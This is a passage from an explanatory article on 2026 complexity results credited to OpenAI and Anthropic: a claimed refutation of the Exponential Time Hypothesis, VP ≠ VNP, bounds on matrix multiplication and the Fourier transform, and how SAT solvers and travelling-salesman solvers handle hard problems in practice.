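steps, apart from a polynomial factor. Because log log n grows more slowly than √log n, the exponent eventually falls below cn for every c above zero. The algorithm even counts the solutions, which is at least as hard as deciding whether one exists.

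### How the algorithm works

*Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation* (Dias and Lima, 2026) explains one version of OpenAI's algorithm, assuming the proof is correct. If the variables fell into two groups of 50 and no condition involved variables from both, a program could count the solutions for each group and multiply the two counts. That would take about 2 × 2⁵⁰ trials instead of 2¹⁰⁰. Hard instances don't split like this, so the algorithm changes the instance until it nearly splits, then works out the count for the original.

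They illustrate the idea with two conditions, "a or b" and "b or c". They give each condition a score of 1 if it holds and 0 if it doesn't, multiply the two scores for each of the eight assignments, and add up the products. The total is the number of solutions, which is 5.

Both conditions mention b, so the instance does not split. We now replace b in the second condition with a mixture, (1 − T) × b + T × c, where T is a number we can choose. The score of "b or c" is b + c − bc, so the second condition's score now depends on T:

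| b | c | Values of a that satisfy "a or b" | Score of second condition | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 − T | 2 − 2T |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |

The total is 5 − 2T. When T is 1, the second condition is just "c or c", so the instance splits into two independent parts. The pair a and b has three solutions and c has one, so the total is 3 × 1 = 3. Because the total is linear in T with slope −2, going back to T = 0 raises it from 3 to 5, which is the count we wanted.

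For a large instance the algorithm works as follows:

1. It splits the instance into many instances with few conditions per variable. It then replaces each variable that still appears often with copies, and adds conditions that force the copies to agree. Each variable now appears in at most three conditions.
2. It replaces the variables in the conditions with mixtures that depend on T. At T = 0 the mixtures are the original variables.
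3. At certain other values of T, the variables fall into groups. A condition can use variables from its own group, but it can depend on other groups only through summaries, such as how many variables in group 3 are true.
4. For each such T, the algorithm goes through every combination of summary values. Once these are fixed, the groups are independent, so it handles them separately and multiplies.
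5. The total is a polynomial in T. From its values and rates of change at enough points, the algorithm reconstructs the polynomial and reads off the value at T = 0.

Smaller groups take less time to search but need more summaries. Using fewer values of T means calculating more rates of change at each one, which also takes a lot of computation. The hard part of the proof is designing a method that keeps the work of searching groups, handling summaries and calculating rates of change all well below 2ⁿ. The number of groups grows roughly as √log n divided by (log log n)², so each group contains a slowly shrinking fraction of the variables, and no fixed fraction needs an exhaustive search.

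This version gives a slightly weaker bound, with (log log n)² in place of log log n. OpenAI proves its main bound by another method, which combines small tables of numbers along a network.

Dias and Lima also show that the simplest form of the method cannot be made to run in polynomial time. Removing b from a condition requires its weight to fall from 1 at T = 0 to 0 at some other T. The weight is a polynomial, which can be zero at only a few points, so the algorithm cannot cut many links at every value of T it uses. On random 3-SAT instances with more than three conditions per variable, they prove that this form almost always takes time at least 2^(c√n), for some constant c > 0, in a model that matches OpenAI's procedure. The proof doesn't cover the table method or other improved versions, so it leaves open how much faster 3-SAT algorithms can get.

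### How large an instance has to be

The O in OpenAI's bound hides a constant. If the constant is 1 and the logarithms are in base 2, the exponents are:

| Variables | log log n | √log n | Exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2¹⁶ = 65,536 | 4 | 4 | n |
| 2⁶⁴, about 2 × 10¹⁹ | 6 | 8 | 0.75n |
| 2²⁵⁶, about 10⁷⁷ | 8 | 16 | 0.5n |
| 2¹⁰²⁴, about 10³⁰⁸ | 10 | 32 | 0.31n |

With 65,536 variables, the bound is no better than trying every assignment. It improves on Hertli's algorithm (exponent 0.39n) only above roughly 2⁵⁵⁰ variables, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

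The real constant is much larger than 1. Using natural logarithms, Dias and Lima calculated that the bound would start to beat brute force at about 10¹²⁶ variables if the constant were 3, and at about 10³⁵¹⁷ if it were 10. They then traced the constants through OpenAI's proof. For instances with a limited number of conditions per variable, the proof guarantees an improvement on brute force only when the total number of variables and conditions, written in binary, has more than a billion digits, which makes the instance too large for anyone to write down.

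Anthropic's algorithm is also impractical. Using a simplified model of the computation required, *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) estimates that no algorithm of its type would help with general 3-SAT below about 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ variables. These figures reflect what present proofs guarantee, and later algorithms may do better.

### What survives without the hypothesis

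Results that assumed ETH lose their support, but many may still be true, as Lance Fortnow points out on the blog Computational Complexity. What happens to each result depends on how many variables it takes to write the problem as 3-SAT.

Some of the lower bounds do fail. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) lists problems that would also have the faster algorithms, including independent set, the problem of finding a given number of points with no lines between them. Swapping lines and gaps turns an independent set into a clique, so for every c above zero, the clique problem on n points would also have an algorithm faster than 2 to the power cn, which ETH rules out.

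If the chosen points must also be connected, no such gain follows. A natural way to express this requirement as 3-SAT conditions uses about n log n variables. Replacing n with n log n in OpenAI's bound gives an exponent of roughly n × √log n × log log n, which is worse than n.

There is no gain for the shortest round trip or for subset sum, which asks whether some of n given numbers add up to a target. The best algorithms for subset sum still take roughly 2 to the power n/2 steps. When the numbers have n digits, the usual translation needs a variable for each digit of each running total, or about n² in all. Fortnow notes that faster algorithms for every problem in NP would require solving 3-SAT in 2 to the power n^o(1) steps, where the inner exponent shrinks towards zero, and OpenAI's algorithm is much slower than that.

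Other problems are in between. One is to find a clique with one point from each of k rows of k points. Trying all kᵏ choices takes 2 to the power O(k log k) steps, and ETH implied that no algorithm could do substantially better. *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]* (2026) reports that the new algorithms are not known to beat this in general, and that the computer scientist Stefan Szeider has proposed keeping the old lower bound as a separate hypothesis.

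A weaker conjecture, the Satisfiability Hypothesis, may replace ETH. Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt proposed it in 1990. In *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) prove that it is equivalent to saying that no 3-SAT algorithm runs in 2 to the power n^(1−ε) steps for any fixed ε above zero. The new algorithms are consistent with this because they divide the exponent by less than any fixed power of n.

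This weaker conjecture still implies lower bounds. Suppose a reduction turns a 3-SAT instance of size s into an instance of another problem of size s². An algorithm that solves the other problem in 2^(N^0.49) steps on inputs of size N would solve 3-SAT in 2^(s^0.98) steps, which the Satisfiability Hypothesis rules out. The other problem would therefore still be very hard, but the lower bound would be less precise than before.

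### Determinants and permanents

Leslie Valiant proposed an algebraic version of P versus NP in 1979. It compares two ways of combining the entries of a square table of numbers. For a table with first row (a, b) and second row (c, d), the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For an n-by-n table, each term is the product of n entries, one from each row and each column. The permanent adds all the terms, while the determinant subtracts half of them. For a 13-by-13 table, each has more than six billion terms.

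We can compute the determinant without adding its terms one by one. Subtracting a multiple of one row from another leaves the determinant unchanged, so we can repeat this until every entry below the diagonal is zero. The determinant is then the product of the diagonal entries. For the rows 1, 2 and 3, 4, subtracting three times the first row from the second leaves 1, 2 and 0, −2, so the determinant is 1 × −2 = −2, which matches the direct calculation 1 × 4 − 2 × 3. The same subtraction changes the permanent from 10 to −2, so this shortcut does not work for permanents. The best known methods for computing the permanent of an n × n table take about 2ⁿ steps.

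The permanent matters because it can count assignments. If a matrix entry is 1 when a worker can do a job and 0 otherwise, the permanent is the number of ways to give n workers a different job each. Finding one assignment takes polynomial time, but Valiant showed that counting them all is as hard as counting the solutions of any problem in NP.

An algebraic circuit is a computation built only from additions, multiplications and constants. VP consists of the families of polynomials, with polynomially many variables and polynomial degree, that algebraic circuits of polynomial size can compute. It contains the determinant. VNP consists of the polynomials we get by taking one from VP, putting 0s and 1s into some of its variables in every possible way, and adding up the results. This sum can have exponentially many terms. The permanent is in VNP, and it is a hardest member, so the two classes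 are equal exactly when the permanent is in VP. (This fails if 1 + 1 = 0, because then plus and minus are the same and the permanent is just the determinant.)

On 23 November 2026 Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs that VP ≠ VNP. Aaronson (2026) reports in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that Anthropic shows circuits for the n-by-n permanent need size exp(Ω((log n)^(4/3))), where Ω means "at least a constant times", and OpenAI shows exp(Ω((log n)^(5/4))). With a constant of 1 and base-2 logarithms, Anthropic's bound is n to the power (log n)^(1/3), which is n³ for a table with 2²⁷ rows (134 million) and n¹⁰ for one with 2¹⁰⁰⁰. The power keeps growing, so the bound eventually exceeds every fixed polynomial, but it is far below 2ⁿ.

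Both proofs end with diagonalisation, which Aaronson thinks lets them avoid the natural proofs barrier. Fortnow, in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), describes Anthropic's argument as splitting into two cases, one using the rank of a matrix (how many of its rows are independent) and the other using diagonalisation. The argument makes almost no use of algebraic geometry, although geometric complexity theory, a long-running research programme, had been developing that subject's tools for this problem.

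P ≠ NP does not follow, because an algebraic circuit can only add and multiply, while an ordinary program can also inspect a number's digits and use them to decide what to do next. A program might therefore solve a problem quickly even if no small algebraic circuit computes the related polynomial. A program that looks for one cheap round trip also doesn't have to compute a polynomial that encodes every possible trip.

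Boolean and algebraic circuits also differ in how hard they are to test. Deciding whether a Boolean circuit ever outputs 1 is NP-complete. We can test whether an algebraic circuit computes a nonzero polynomial by giving it random inputs. If a nonzero polynomial has degree d and we pick each input at random from 100d possible values, the result is zero at most 1% of the time.

*A Little Derandomization Goes a Long Way* (2026) notes that if the only constants allowed are 1 and −1, VP = VNP would give every problem in NP polynomial-size Boolean circuits. So a proof that some problem in NP has no such circuits would also separate these versions of VP and VNP, but we can't conclude anything definite about Boolean circuits from separating VP and VNP.

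### What Lean checks and what people still have to check

Both companies also released proofs in Lean, a proof assistant like the one that checked the value of BB(5). If Lean accepts a proof, a hidden gap in the reasoning is very unlikely. The remaining risk is a bug in Lean itself. According to Anthropic's repository, the VP ≠ VNP proof was also checked with nanoda, an independently written program.

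Lean cannot check whether the formal statement means what its authors intended, so people still have to read the definitions and the final statement. For example, if running time were defined so that multiplying two numbers of any length counted as a single step, some very slow algorithms would look fast. Lean would accept a valid proof that used this definition, but the theorem would not refute ETH.

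The formal statement may also be weaker than the one in the paper. OpenAI's Lean proof gives a slightly weaker time bound than its paper, but Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času* ("OpenAI has published a proof refuting the exponential time hypothesis") reports that the weaker bound is still enough to refute ETH. Eurasia Review warns that a check of the separation VP ≠ VNP does not necessarily cover every numerical bound in the papers.

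Impagliazzo, Paturi and Williams are organising an independent review of the ETH proofs. They wrote that their participation should not count as certification and asked OpenAI for all its raw data. Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial* ("OpenAI says its AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis") reports that OpenAI agreed to publish the data and pay for a conference. A day before the announcement, a panel of mathematical advisers had recommended that companies not choose their own reviewers in advance, because this gives some researchers earlier access than others. The University of California San Diego described the review on 19 November, and Eurasia Review's 3 December article reports no verdict.

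The case against ETH also rests on work from outside the companies. Within days of the announcement, the computer scientists Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali posted simpler versions of the proof. Kintali gives a separate algorithm for each ε above zero that takes 2^(εn) steps, up to a polynomial factor, which is enough to refute the hypothesis. On 25 November, Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass released another argument against it.

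The proof of VP ≠ VNP had less human support when it appeared. NDTV quotes Anthropic's documentation: "No human mathematician has checked the proof."

### How complexity theorists have reacted

Williams, who had publicly doubted ETH for years, told AFP that he felt vindicated (The Standard, 2026). He thinks the result could lead to much more efficient computation in many areas. Impagliazzo was less pleased, because he would have preferred a human to find the proof and explain the thinking behind it, which he considers often more valuable than the solution. He expects no immediate consequences for most people and sees no present threat to security, though he said that later improvements might require stronger encryption.

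Fortnow had not verified OpenAI's proof when he wrote about it, but thought it safe to assume that ETH was false. Aaronson presumes that proofs released by either company are correct unless someone shows otherwise. He reports that the refutation of ETH lowered his confidence in P ≠ NP from 97% to 95%, and that the VP ≠ VNP result raised it to 96%.

Fortnow and Aaronson disagree about how close a proof of P ≠ NP is. On 24 November Fortnow called VP ≠ VNP the most important complexity result of the year so far, but wrote that P versus NP remains "far out of reach for man or machine", because the new proof offers no way to handle the full power of ordinary computation. The next day Aaronson (2026) wrote in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* that he felt for the first time that a proof "is not far". OpenAI had just announced a lower bound on the computation needed to multiply matrices,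 which he had never expected to be much easier to prove than P ≠ NP.

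## How much can better algorithms still gain?

A matrix is a rectangular table of numbers, and multiplying matrices makes up much of the work in scientific simulation, image processing and neural networks. The method taught in school takes about n³ steps to multiply two n-by-n matrices. Researchers have repeatedly lowered that exponent since 1969, and in October 2026 OpenAI lowered it to 2.25. In November the company announced a proof that no algebraic method can go lower. If the proof is right, any remaining gains must come from something other than a lower exponent.

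### Strassen's seven products

To multiply two matrices, we pair each row of the first with each column of the second, multiply the matching entries and add the results. If the first matrix has rows (a, b) and (c, d) and the second has rows (e, f) and (g, h), their product has rows (ae + bg, af + bh) and (ce + dg, cf + dh). This takes eight multiplications.

The German mathematician Volker Strassen reportedly set out to prove that eight was the minimum, according to Quanta Magazine's *Mathematicians Inch Closer to Matrix Multiplication Goal* (2021), and found a way to do it with seven:

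- M₁ = (a + d)(e + h)
- M₂ = (c + d)e
- M₃ = a(f − h)
- M₄ = d(g − e)
- M₅ = (a + b)h
- M₆ = (c − a)(e + f)
- M₇ = (b − d)(g + h)

The top row of the answer is M₁ + M₄ − M₅ + M₇ and M₃ + M₅. The bottom row is M₂ + M₄ and M₁ − M₂ + M₃ + M₆. For example, if the first matrix has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4) and the second has rows (5, 6) and (7, 8), the seven products, M₁ to M₇, are 65, 35, −2, 8, 24, 22 and −30. The top-left entry is 65 + 8 − 24 − 30 = 19, which matches the standard calculation, 1 × 5 + 2 × 7.

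For single numbers this isn't worthwhile, because it saves one multiplication but needs 18 additions and subtractions instead of four. But the formulas never change the order of the factors in a product, so they also work when the letters stand for matrices, for which order matters. To multiply two 1,024-by-1,024 matrices, we can cut each into four 512-by-512 blocks, apply the formulas to the blocks, and compute each of the seven smaller products the same way. After ten rounds the blocks are single numbers, and the method has used 7¹⁰ = 282,475,249 multiplications, compared with 8¹⁰ = 1,073,741,824 for the school method. In general, if n = 2ᵏ, multiplying two n-by-n matrices takes 7ᵏ multiplications, which equals n to the power log₂ 7, or about n²·⁸¹.

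The additions don't change this exponent, because adding two matrices takes only n² steps, but they do affect the constant. Over all ten rounds they bring the total to 1.97 billion operations, only 8% below the school method's 2.15 billion. Programmers who use Strassen's method therefore stop cutting while the blocks are still fairly large, and multiply those blocks in the ordinary way.

### AlphaEvolve and the small cases

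Any scheme that multiplies m-by-m matrices with r products, without swapping the factors in any product, gives an algorithm with exponent log r / log m. The exponent of matrix multiplication, ω, is the lowest number that these exponents can reach or approach.

For 2-by-2 matrices, seven products is the minimum, as *Improving the Leading Constant of Matrix Multiplication* (2024) notes. The best known schemes for 3-by-3 matrices use 23, which gives an exponent of 2.85, worse than Strassen's. A 3-by-3 scheme would need 21 or fewer products to improve on Strassen's exponent, and *So Many Ways to Multiply 3×3 Matrices* (2026) cites an October 2026 paper showing that no scheme can use fewer than 21.

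Two rounds of Strassen's method multiply a pair of 4-by-4 matrices using 49 multiplications. In May 2025 Google DeepMind announced that AlphaEvolve, a system that improves computer programs, had found a scheme with 48. Such a scheme consists of 2,304 coefficients that must satisfy 4,096 equations. A standard way to search for one is to start with random coefficients, adjust them step by step to reduce the errors in the equations, and then round them to exact values. AlphaEvolve modified the program that does this search. Google's Gemini models generated changes to the code, an automatic test ran each version and recorded the fewest multiplications it achieved, and the best versions became the starting points for more changes.

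Checking the result is much easier than finding it. A member of the Lean community expanded the formulas with ordinary algebra software and confirmed that they give the right product. According to the website Mentat, Abraham Waksman had needed only 46 products in 1970, so the popular description of the result as the first improvement in 56 years is wrong. But Waksman's method swaps the order of multiplications, so it doesn't work on blocks. Repeating AlphaEvolve's scheme on blocks gives an exponent of 2.79, slightly better than Strassen's but far from the record.

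### From 2.81 to 9/4

The record exponents came from a different approach, the laser method, which Strassen introduced in 1986. It starts from an operation that takes little computation and contains several overlapping matrix products. Combining many copies of the operation and setting some of the variables to zero leaves products that no longer overlap. Strassen used the method to prove that ω is below 2.48, according to Quanta Magazine's *New Breakthrough Brings Matrix Multiplication Closer to Ideal* (2024). Don Coppersmith and Shmuel Winograd lowered the bound to 2.376 in 1990, and it has fallen by less than 0.005 in the 36 years since. Alman and Vassilevska Williams reached 2.37286, and by August 2026 the record was Google DeepMind's 2.371177.

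On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released a proof that ω is at most 9/4. It starts from polynomials, which are much cheaper to multiply than matrices. Pass (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings*, generalizes one of its main steps. Suppose we want to multiply a polynomial A by six others, P₁ to P₆, all with two coefficients:

1. Multiply A by the five differences P₁ − zP₂, P₂ − zP₃, and so on up to P₅ − zP₆, where z is the polynomials' variable.
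2. Multiply the five results by 1, z, z², z³ and z⁴, which only shifts their coefficients, and add them up. Everything cancels except AP₁ − z⁵AP₆.
3. AP₁ occupies positions 0 to 2 and z⁵AP₆ starts at position 5, so we can read off AP₁. The differences then give AP₂, AP₃ and the rest.

Five multiplications have now produced six products. Positions 3 and 4 are still empty, and they can hold part of a seventh product if we multiply its coefficients by a tiny number and add them to the differences. The drawback is that each difference then has three coefficients instead of two.

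With c multiplications in place of five, the method gives c + 2 outputs. Pass repeats it in many variables until the polynomials shrink to single coefficients, at which point the task is ordinary matrix multiplication. The exponent can then get as close as we like to

(3/2) × log(1 + 3/(c − 1)) / log(1 + 2/c).

The 2/c term is the gain in outputs, and the 3/(c − 1) term is the loss from the longer polynomials. The formula gives 2.367 for c = 10 and 2.261 for c = 100, and approaches 3/2 × 3/2 = 9/4 as c grows.

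Outside researchers have confirmed this upper bound several times. *Tensor value and the 9/4 bound for matrix multiplication* (Doğan, Lysikov and colleagues, 2026) proves it by a partly different route and includes its own Lean formalization. This proof holds over every field, meaning every number system with addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, while OpenAI's October proof covered only the complex numbers. The paper also shows that applying one of the new ideas to an operation that Strassen studied in 1987 gives a bound of 2.3212 in a few lines. That bound is better than all the laser-method records, and its proof needs little beyond ingredients that researchers had known for decades.

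*Multiplying matrices via polynomials* (Amanov, van den Berg and Zuiddam, 2026) proves that combining the October proof's ingredients under that proof's rules cannot give an exponent below 9/4. The result left open whether different ingredients could do better.

### The claimed lower bound

Until November the only known lower bound on ω was 2, because the product of two n × n matrices has n² entries. On 24 November OpenAI released a 111-page manuscript, *The matrix multiplication exponent is nine fourths*, which claims that no algorithm can bring ω below 9/4. The claim covers arithmetic circuits over any field that use the operations +, −, × and ÷. According to Computational Complexity's *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026), OpenAI shows that every such circuit needs at least n²·²⁵/2 multiplications or divisions, not counting multiplications by fixed constants. Additions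 and subtractions are not counted either.

For n = 16 the formula gives 256, the number of entries in the answer. For n = 10,000 it gives 500 million, five times the number of entries.

The proof is by contradiction, and the Russian technology site iXBT outlines it in *OpenAI заявила, что нашла математический предел скорости умножения матриц* ("OpenAI says it has found the mathematical limit on the speed of matrix multiplication"). It uses the seemingly unrelated problem of checking that none of several separate lists contains a repeated item. Algebra can express this check. For example, for a list x, y, z, the product (x − y)(x − z)(y − z) is zero exactly when two items are equal. OpenAI argues that if ω were below 9/4, circuits for checking the lists could be made smaller than the minimum size established by an earlier theorem. According to Dir.bg's *OpenAI твърди, че е решена десетилетна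 математическа загадка за умножението на матрици* ("OpenAI claims a decades-old mathematical puzzle about matrix multiplication is solved"), the tools for shrinking the circuits come from a companion paper on the geometry of tensors, the three-dimensional tables of coefficients that describe operations such as matrix multiplication.

OpenAI's Lean proof covers only circuits without division, while the manuscript allows division. This gap probably matters little for the exponent because, according to *Improving the Leading Constant*, Strassen proved that any algebraic algorithm for multiplying matrices can be converted into one that uses only products of sums and has the same exponent.

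No outside expert had confirmed the lower bound when iXBT and other outlets reported it. OpenAI calls its collection of manuscripts "raw research data", and it withdrew three of its October papers because of a sign error, according to Xataka's *Hemos pasado 57 años buscando el 'santo grial' de las multiplicaciones* ("We have spent 57 years looking for the 'holy grail' of multiplications"). A later paper, *Deterministic Verification and Computation of Real Matrix Products* (2026), lists OpenAI's bound as an assumption. The lower bound therefore has less support than the upper bound, though the Lean proof makes a basic error in the division-free case unlikely.

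Even if the result is correct, it does not cover Boolean circuits. Bill Gasarch expects the same bound to hold for them, but nobody has proved it. He writes that ω = 2 might still be right.

### The fast Fourier transform

OpenAI released a similar pair of bounds for the Fourier transform on the same day. The transform converts n samples of a signal, such as a sound recording, into the strengths of n frequencies. Each strength is a weighted sum of all n samples, so the direct method takes about n² steps. The fast Fourier transform (FFT), which James Cooley and John Tukey made famous in 1965, separates the even-numbered samples from the odd-numbered ones, transforms each half the same way, and combines the results in about n more steps. The list can be halved log₂ n times, and each round of combining takes about n steps, so the FFT takes about n log n steps in total. For a million samples,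 that is about 20 million steps instead of a trillion.

OpenAI's paper, *The logarithmic exponent of finite Fourier transforms*, claims that the minimum number of steps needed to compute a Fourier transform of n values is n × (log n)^(1/2 + o(1)), as Aaronson reports, where o(1) is a term that shrinks to zero as n grows. Each step is a linear gate in a circuit, which takes two earlier values f and g and outputs λf + μg for fixed numbers λ and μ. In October OpenAI had lowered the exponent of log n only very slightly below 1. The matching lower bound is the bigger advance. As *An Omega((n log n)/R) Lower Bound for Fourier Transform Computation* (2014) explains, nobody had proved that the transform needs more than a constant times n steps without making strong assumptions about the circuit. Root.cz (2026) reports that the main claims have Lean proofs.

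Root.cz's further suggestion that the new algorithm could affect mobile networks and medical scanners seems doubtful. Ignoring constants and the o(1), the algorithm is faster than the FFT by a factor of √(log₂ n), which is only about 4.5 for a million samples. If each of its steps took 100 times as long as an FFT step, it would be faster only when √(log₂ n) exceeded 100, which requires more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ samples.

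### Galactic algorithms

The computer scientists Richard Lipton and Ken Regan coined the term "galactic algorithm" for a method with an excellent growth rate that nobody could use on any input that fits on Earth. Pass describes his own matrix algorithm as galactic because its hidden constants are enormous. The proof that OpenAI released in October does not construct an algorithm, and *What the Machine Invented* (2026) notes that the proof gives no matrix size at which the method would be competitive. The algorithms that refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis have the same weakness.

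We can calculate where a matrix algorithm with exponent 2.25 would overtake Strassen's if its constant were K times larger. It wins when

K × n²·²⁵ < n²·⁸⁰⁷, or n > K^1.79.

If the constant K is ten billion, n must exceed about 9 × 10¹⁷. Each matrix would then have nearly 10³⁶ entries, far more than all the world's computers could store. If K were only 1,000, the crossover would be at about n = 240,000, and a large computer can store matrices of that size. Reducing the constant would therefore help much more in practice than any further reduction in the exponent.

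Galactic algorithms are still useful to theorists. *A Matrix Lee-Sidford Barrier and Faster Semidefinite Programming* (2026) uses the 9/4 bound to lower the theoretical running time of a method for solving certain optimization problems.

### What a lower bound leaves open

If OpenAI's proof is correct, no arithmetic circuit can multiply every pair of 10,000-by-10,000 matrices with fewer than 500 million multiplications and divisions. Greater intelligence would not change this, just as it would not let anyone find the largest of n numbers with fewer than n − 1 comparisons.

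Algorithms may still be able to improve a lot before they reach that limit. At this size, Strassen's method uses about 170 billion multiplications, 340 times the lower bound, if it cuts the blocks down to single numbers. Nobody knows how much of that gap a better algorithm could close. The bound is on the number of operations, so it doesn't limit how quickly a machine performs each one or how many it performs at once.

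Matrices with special structure can take far fewer operations to multiply. If each row of two 10,000-by-10,000 matrices has only ten nonzero entries, their product takes at most a million multiplications. The number of operations also depends on the matrices' shape. Amanov and colleagues show that multiplying an n²-by-n matrix by an n-by-n² matrix takes little more than n⁴ operations, which is close to the minimum because the product has n⁴ entries.

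Accepting a less accurate answer can also reduce the work, but only up to a point. According to Dir.bg, OpenAI's lower bound also applies to border rank, which allows formulas that get arbitrarily close to the exact answer, so only methods that tolerate a fixed amount of error can avoid the bound. One such method treats a matrix product as the sum of n simpler matrices, each made from one column of the first matrix and one row of the second. It computes a random sample of s of these and scales up their total, which takes s × n² multiplications. The typical error shrinks only in proportion to 1/√s, so high accuracy requires many multiplications.

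We can check a claimed answer C for A × B without computing the product. Rūsiņš Freivalds's method picks a random column r of 0s and 1s and compares A(Br) with Cr. Each trial takes about 3n² multiplications and exposes a wrong answer at least half the time, so twenty trials miss it less than once in a million. *Deterministic Verification and Computation of Real Matrix Products* argues that without randomness, checking a product of real matrices has the same exponent as computing it.

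## Why are many hard problems solved every day?

If P ≠ NP, every algorithm for an NP-complete problem takes more than polynomial time on some instances. Logistics companies and software developers still solve such problems every day, because their instances are seldom the hardest ones or they don't need an exact answer. Gwern's essay *Complexity no Bar to AI* lists several ways around worst-case hardness, including using the structure of the instances, accepting an approximate answer, making random choices and changing the question. None of them works for every problem, and encryption depends on problems for which all of them fail.

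### How SAT solvers use structure

A SAT solver looks for true-or-false values that satisfy a list of conditions, as in 3-SAT, except that a condition can have any number of options. Suppose an instance includes these three conditions among many others:

1. not a, or not c, or d
2. not c, or e
3. not d, or not e

The solver chooses a value for one variable at a time. After each choice it propagates, which means that whenever all but one of a condition's options are false, it sets the last one to true. Suppose it sets a to true, then makes 50 choices unrelated to these conditions, then sets c to true. Condition 1 now forces d to be true and condition 2 forces e to be true, which breaks condition 3.

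A simple search would make c false and carry on. But each time it later changed one of the 50 choices and tried c again, it would run into the same failure, up to 2⁵⁰ times. A modern solver traces the failure to its causes, a and c, and adds the condition "not a, or not c" to the list. This is called clause learning. The solver then returns to the point just after it chose a, where the new condition forces c to be false.

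Solvers also restart often. They discard all their current choices but keep the learned conditions, so an unlucky early choice doesn't delay the search for long. After a restart, they usually begin with the variables involved in recent failures.

According to Gwern, planning problems written in this form can have millions of variables and conditions, and people routinely use SAT solvers in computer security and theorem proving. These instances are easier to solve partly because they describe things people have designed. In an instance that describes a computer chip, for example, the chip's inputs determine nearly all the other variables, so a few choices can settle thousands of values. But nobody can fully explain why solvers do so well.

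Some small instances are too hard for these solvers. One example is whether n + 1 pigeons can fit into n holes with no two sharing a hole. When a solver of this kind finds that an instance has no solution, its learned conditions amount to a proof in a simple logical system called resolution. In 1985 Armin Haken showed that every resolution proof of the pigeonhole fact is exponentially long, a lower bound that doesn't depend on any unproven conjecture. People immediately see that the pigeons can't fit because they count them, but resolution has no short way to count.

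Random instances can also be hard. Average-case hardness is the difficulty of typical instances drawn from some source, rather than the worst ones. In random 3-SAT, it depends on the number of conditions per variable. Below about 4.27 conditions per variable, nearly every large instance has a solution, and above that almost none do. The hardest instances for their size are close to this threshold. These instances lack the structure that solvers exploit in designed systems, so one with a thousand variables can be harder than a million-variable instance that comes from a chip.

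### The travelling salesman

The *Washington Post* once claimed that a laptop would need 1,000 years to find the best route between 22 cities. That assumes the laptop tries every route. Bellman's 1962 method finds the best route in about two billion steps, or two seconds. The University of Waterloo's *korea81998*, which quotes the newspaper's claim, reports the shortest walking tour of 81,998 bars in South Korea, out of about 2 × 10³⁶⁷³⁰⁸ possible tours.

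Finding a good tour and proving that none is shorter are separate tasks. To find good tours, programs use heuristics that start with any tour and repeatedly replace a few links with others that make it shorter. Keld Helsgaun, who wrote the leading program, received the Korean data on 10 December 2024. According to the University of Waterloo's *korea81998 Computation*, he had a tour within 0.1% of the shortest an hour later and found the shortest the next day. Proving it was the shortest took until March 2025. The whole project used about 44 years of processor time.

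The proof needs a lower bound on the length of every tour. The researchers give each link a fraction from 0 to 1 instead of deciding whether to use it, and count that fraction of the link's length towards the total. The fractions at each stop must add up to 2, because a tour arrives and leaves once. Every real tour obeys this rule, so the smallest total that the fractions allow cannot exceed the length of the shortest tour. Linear programming, a standard method, finds that smallest total quickly.

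Suppose six towns form two groups of three, with 1 km between towns in the same group and 10 km between towns in different groups. The fractions that give the shortest total length form a separate triangle in each group, for a total of 6 km. But a tour has to leave each group and come back, so we can add a rule that the fractions on the links between the groups must add up to at least 2. This raises the lower bound to 24 km. A tour with two links inside each group and two between them is exactly 24 km long, so no tour can be shorter.

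Large instances need millions of extra rules. When new rules no longer help much, the program picks a link and splits the problem in two, one part with the link and one without it. For the 24,978 places in Sweden, University of Waterloo's *SW24978* records the progress:

| Date | Best tour | Lower bound | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2001 | 855,683 | 855,331 | 0.041% |
| March 2003 | 855,597 | 855,493 | 0.012% |
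| June 2003 | 855,597 | 855,528 | 0.008% |
| May 2004 | 855,597 | 855,597 | none |

Within two days of finding their first tour, the researchers knew that it was at most 0.041% longer than the shortest possible one. They spent most of the 85 or so processor-years ruling out the last 69 units of possible excess length. The final run split the problem into 167,263 parts and ended in January 2004. According to the University of Waterloo, the researchers then spent until May checking the 14.8 million rules they had used.

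A delivery company would have no reason to pay for that proof, since the tour did not change after March 2003. But a heuristic's best answer is not always optimal. In 2021, the University of Waterloo team was trying to prove that a tour of 57,912 Dutch monuments was the shortest when it found one 131 metres shorter, on a route of about 20,000 km.

Difficulty depends on more than size. Solving a tour of 49,687 British pubs took 250 processor-years, nearly six times as long as solving the larger Korean one. The researchers had changed their methods between the two, and they say they don't know whether they just got lucky with the new ones. Solving particular maps, however large, is consistent with the problem being NP-complete, because the worst maps of that size could still be much harder.

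### Approximation

For some problems, a fast algorithm can guarantee an answer close to the best one. Suppose a direct trip between two places is never longer than a detour through a third. We can then find a round trip at most twice as long as the shortest:

1. Find the shortest network of links that connects all the places. Fast algorithms exist for this.
2. Walk along every link of the network twice, which visits every place and returns to the start.
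3. Skip any place already visited, which never makes the trip longer.

Removing one link from the best tour leaves a network that still connects all the places, so the shortest such network is at most as long as the best tour. Walking each link of the shortest network twice therefore gives a route at most twice as long as the best tour. In 1976 Nicos Christofides reduced this factor from 2 to 1.5.

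One-way streets make the problem harder because the distance from A to B may differ from the distance from B to A. Nautilus' *One Way Salesman Finds Fast Path Home* describes how Ola Svensson, Jakub Tarnawski and László Végh developed the first algorithm that guarantees a trip within a fixed factor of the shortest in this case. Earlier methods either took too long or could produce unusable routes.

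### Randomness

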